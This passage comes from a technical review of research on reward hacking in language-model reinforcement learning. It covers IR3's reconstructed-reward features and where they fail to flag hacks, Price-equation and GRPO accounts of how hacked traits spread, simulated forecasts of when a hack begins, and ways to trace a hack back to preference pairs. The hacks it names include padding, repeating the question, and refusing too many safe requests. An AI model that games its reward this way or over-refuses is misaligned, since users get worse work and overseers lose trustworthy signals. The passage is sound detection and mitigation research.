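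The index can miss a hack that has spread to all responses. If the ordinary responses also repeat the question, with a mean contribution of 1.3, the index for repetition falls to 1 and IR3 doesn't flag it. The index can also flag a harmless feature because it is rare in ordinary responses. If a feature contributes 1 point in 1 percent of ordinary responses and nothing in the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so appearing in a quarter of the hacked examples gives it an index of 2.4. A cooking feature could be flagged this way if the known hacks happen to be mostly about cooking.

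### What IR3 found

The experiments covered three kinds of hacking: padding, refusing too many safe requests, and an artificial case in which optimizing a stand-in reward lowers the true one. The reconstructed rewards had correlations of at least 0.89 with the originals. If these are ordinary linear correlations, up to about a fifth of the variation remains unexplained, which is enough to hide a rare hack. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards beat the original policies in 48 to 52 percent of comparisons, so the two were about equally good overall, but they could still have different faults.

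The feature scores also separated hacked from honest responses better than simple thresholds on the reward did, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.58 to 0.79. Beigi and colleagues also report precision above 90 percent, though they apply this figure to the features in their abstract and to the responses in their introduction. A detector with high precision raises few false alarms but can still miss many hacks.

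They report that all four repairs reduced hacking and kept other capabilities within 3 percent of the original policy's. Unlike the studies of HARVE and patterning, this one trained policies on the edited reward. It therefore tests the step at which Lamparth and colleagues expect one bias to replace another, but only for the features it measured.

IR3 doesn't link its features to preference pairs. Someone who has the pairs could run the reconstructed network on both responses in each pair and list the pairs where the chosen response repeats the question more. These pairs would be candidates, like those Xiao and Aranguri found with their probe, and would need the same retraining test. The original reward model may represent repetition quite differently from the network IR3 built to imitate it.

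### Why a trait becomes more common

Arguments about which traits reinforcement learning favors have mostly been qualitative. In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, for example, training favors a pattern of thinking to the extent that the behavior it produces causes the pattern to be selected. The model also accounts for how likely each pattern was to begin with.

To quantify such arguments, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that they verified it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. They are especially interested in the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, because knowing these pressures could allow an intervention to address the cause.

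Related work borrows its mathematics from evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. Write ω for a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and z for the response's trait score. If training doesn't change the score of any given response, then

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and z.

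Suppose 10 percent of responses hack, with z = 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, and an update makes each hack 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the hacking rate rises to 15 percent. The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the update, but it becomes informative when we know where ω comes from.

In the simplest case, each response's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. The covariance of ω and z is then proportional to the covariance of the reward and z. If the reward is a sum of parts, such as the three features from the IR3 example, its covariance with z is the sum of the parts' covariances with z. With a hacking rate p of 10 percent, each part contributes p × (1 − p), or 0.09, times its average difference between hacked and honest responses. If every honest response scores like the one in the table, repetition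 contributes +0.126, correct steps −0.081 and hedging −0.009. The total is +0.036, so hacking spreads because repetition adds more than correct steps and hedging subtract.

A trait can covary positively with the reward without directly raising it. Suppose 60 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones restate the problem, and the reward depends only on correctness. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 90 percent and changes nothing else, restating rises from 40 to 56 percent. Restating becomes more common only because it is correlated with correctness, much as confidence rose with other features in the earlier example of bias substitution.

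*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* examines trait changes in a small artificial setting with a fixed number of prompts and possible responses. The researchers keep the rewards the same and change which responses carry the trait, so only the trait's course differs between runs. They then compare that course with the sum of the covariances from each step. The two must agree by algebra in this setting, so their agreement confirms the calculation but can't show how well the approach would work in a large model, where researchers have to estimate the covariances from samples.

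### Forecasting a hack before the run

The same reasoning can be turned into a forecast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If a behavior appears in a fraction π of responses and those responses have an average advantage A, the report gives its push per batch as

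constant × π × A.

A behavior that appears in 10 percent of responses and has an advantage of 0.5 therefore gets a push of 0.05 times the constant, while one that appears in 1 percent and has an advantage of 2 gets only 0.02 times the constant. When a behavior adds a fixed number of points to the reward, its advantage over the group average shrinks as it becomes more common, so the push again includes the factor π × (1 − π) from the previous section.

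The researchers measured each behavior's prevalence and average advantage in the SFT model, before reinforcement learning began. They agree with earlier work that this model already shows most safety-related behaviors, but they found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common those behaviors were. Across 318 training runs, using prevalence and advantage together gave more accurate predictions than using prevalence alone. The predictions still depend on the average advantage measured at the start, which will change if the rest of the policy's responses improve.

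Forecasting when a hack begins is harder, because the policy first has to produce it by chance. If 1 in 1,000 responses contains the hack, a batch of 512 responses has only about a 40 percent chance of containing one. Hacking could therefore start at quite different times in two otherwise identical runs. *SimHack* (2026) accounts for this by simulating the run many times. It first fits two functions to completed reference runs, one for how training amplifies existing tendencies and one for the new changes each update adds. Each simulated step then draws prompts from the planned training data, samples behaviors at their current rates and updates those rates. Together, the simulations give a range of possible starting times without carrying out the planned run.

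The simulation includes the choice of prompts, so a developer could rerun it without a suspicious group of prompts and see whether the hack starts later. This could trace a predicted hack to those prompts, but not to other parts of the training data. Its accuracy would depend on how well the fitted functions still apply in the new run.

### From a hacked response to a preference pair

Each kind of analysis needs something more before it reaches the preference data.

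| What the analysis identifies | What it would take to reach preference pairs |
|---|---|
| A group of hacked responses | Gradients from the reward model for those responses and for the pairs |
| A direction in the policy's weights | Pair gradients of the same policy, which exist only if it was trained with DPO |
| A feature in a reconstructed reward | The feature's value in both responses of every pair |
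| The advantage of hacked responses | A breakdown of the reward model's scores by pair |

GRIFT's fingerprints can't be compared directly with the preference pairs used to train a reward model, for the reason given in the first row. A fingerprint is a direction in the policy's parameters and a pair's gradient is a direction in the reward model's parameters, so their inner product has no meaning.

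Scores provide a bridge. The formula for a small step in the first section gives the effect of one pair on the score of any response. Applied to a hacked and an honest response to the same prompt, it gives

hacked response's lead ≈ starting lead + sum over pairs of η × error weight × (g(chosen) − g(rejected)) · (g(hacked) − g(honest)).

In the toy example from the first section, the single training pair adds 0.475 × (0.1, 0.6) · (−0.1, 0.6), or about 0.17, to the longer response's reward margin, enough to reverse the ranking. Multiplying this contribution by p × (1 − p) gives the pair's share of the first reinforcement learning update toward the hack, before any reward normalization.

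With thousands of pairs, most pairs' individual shares of the hack's advantage would be tiny. A researcher could replace each pair's gradient with its weighted sum of atoms and add up the shares by component. This might show that a length component supplies most of the hack's advantage and a politeness component almost none. Neither GRIFT nor IR3 includes this calculation. Both parts of it have weaknesses, because the gradients may change during reward model training and the policy may later find hacks whose gradients look nothing like those of the first ones.

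The retraining test described earlier would require training a new reward model without the pairs that have the largest shares, then training a new policy on its scores. When a policy starts hacking depends partly on chance, so each reward model needs several policy runs. With only one run, a delay in hacking could be mistaken for evidence that removing the pairs had prevented it.
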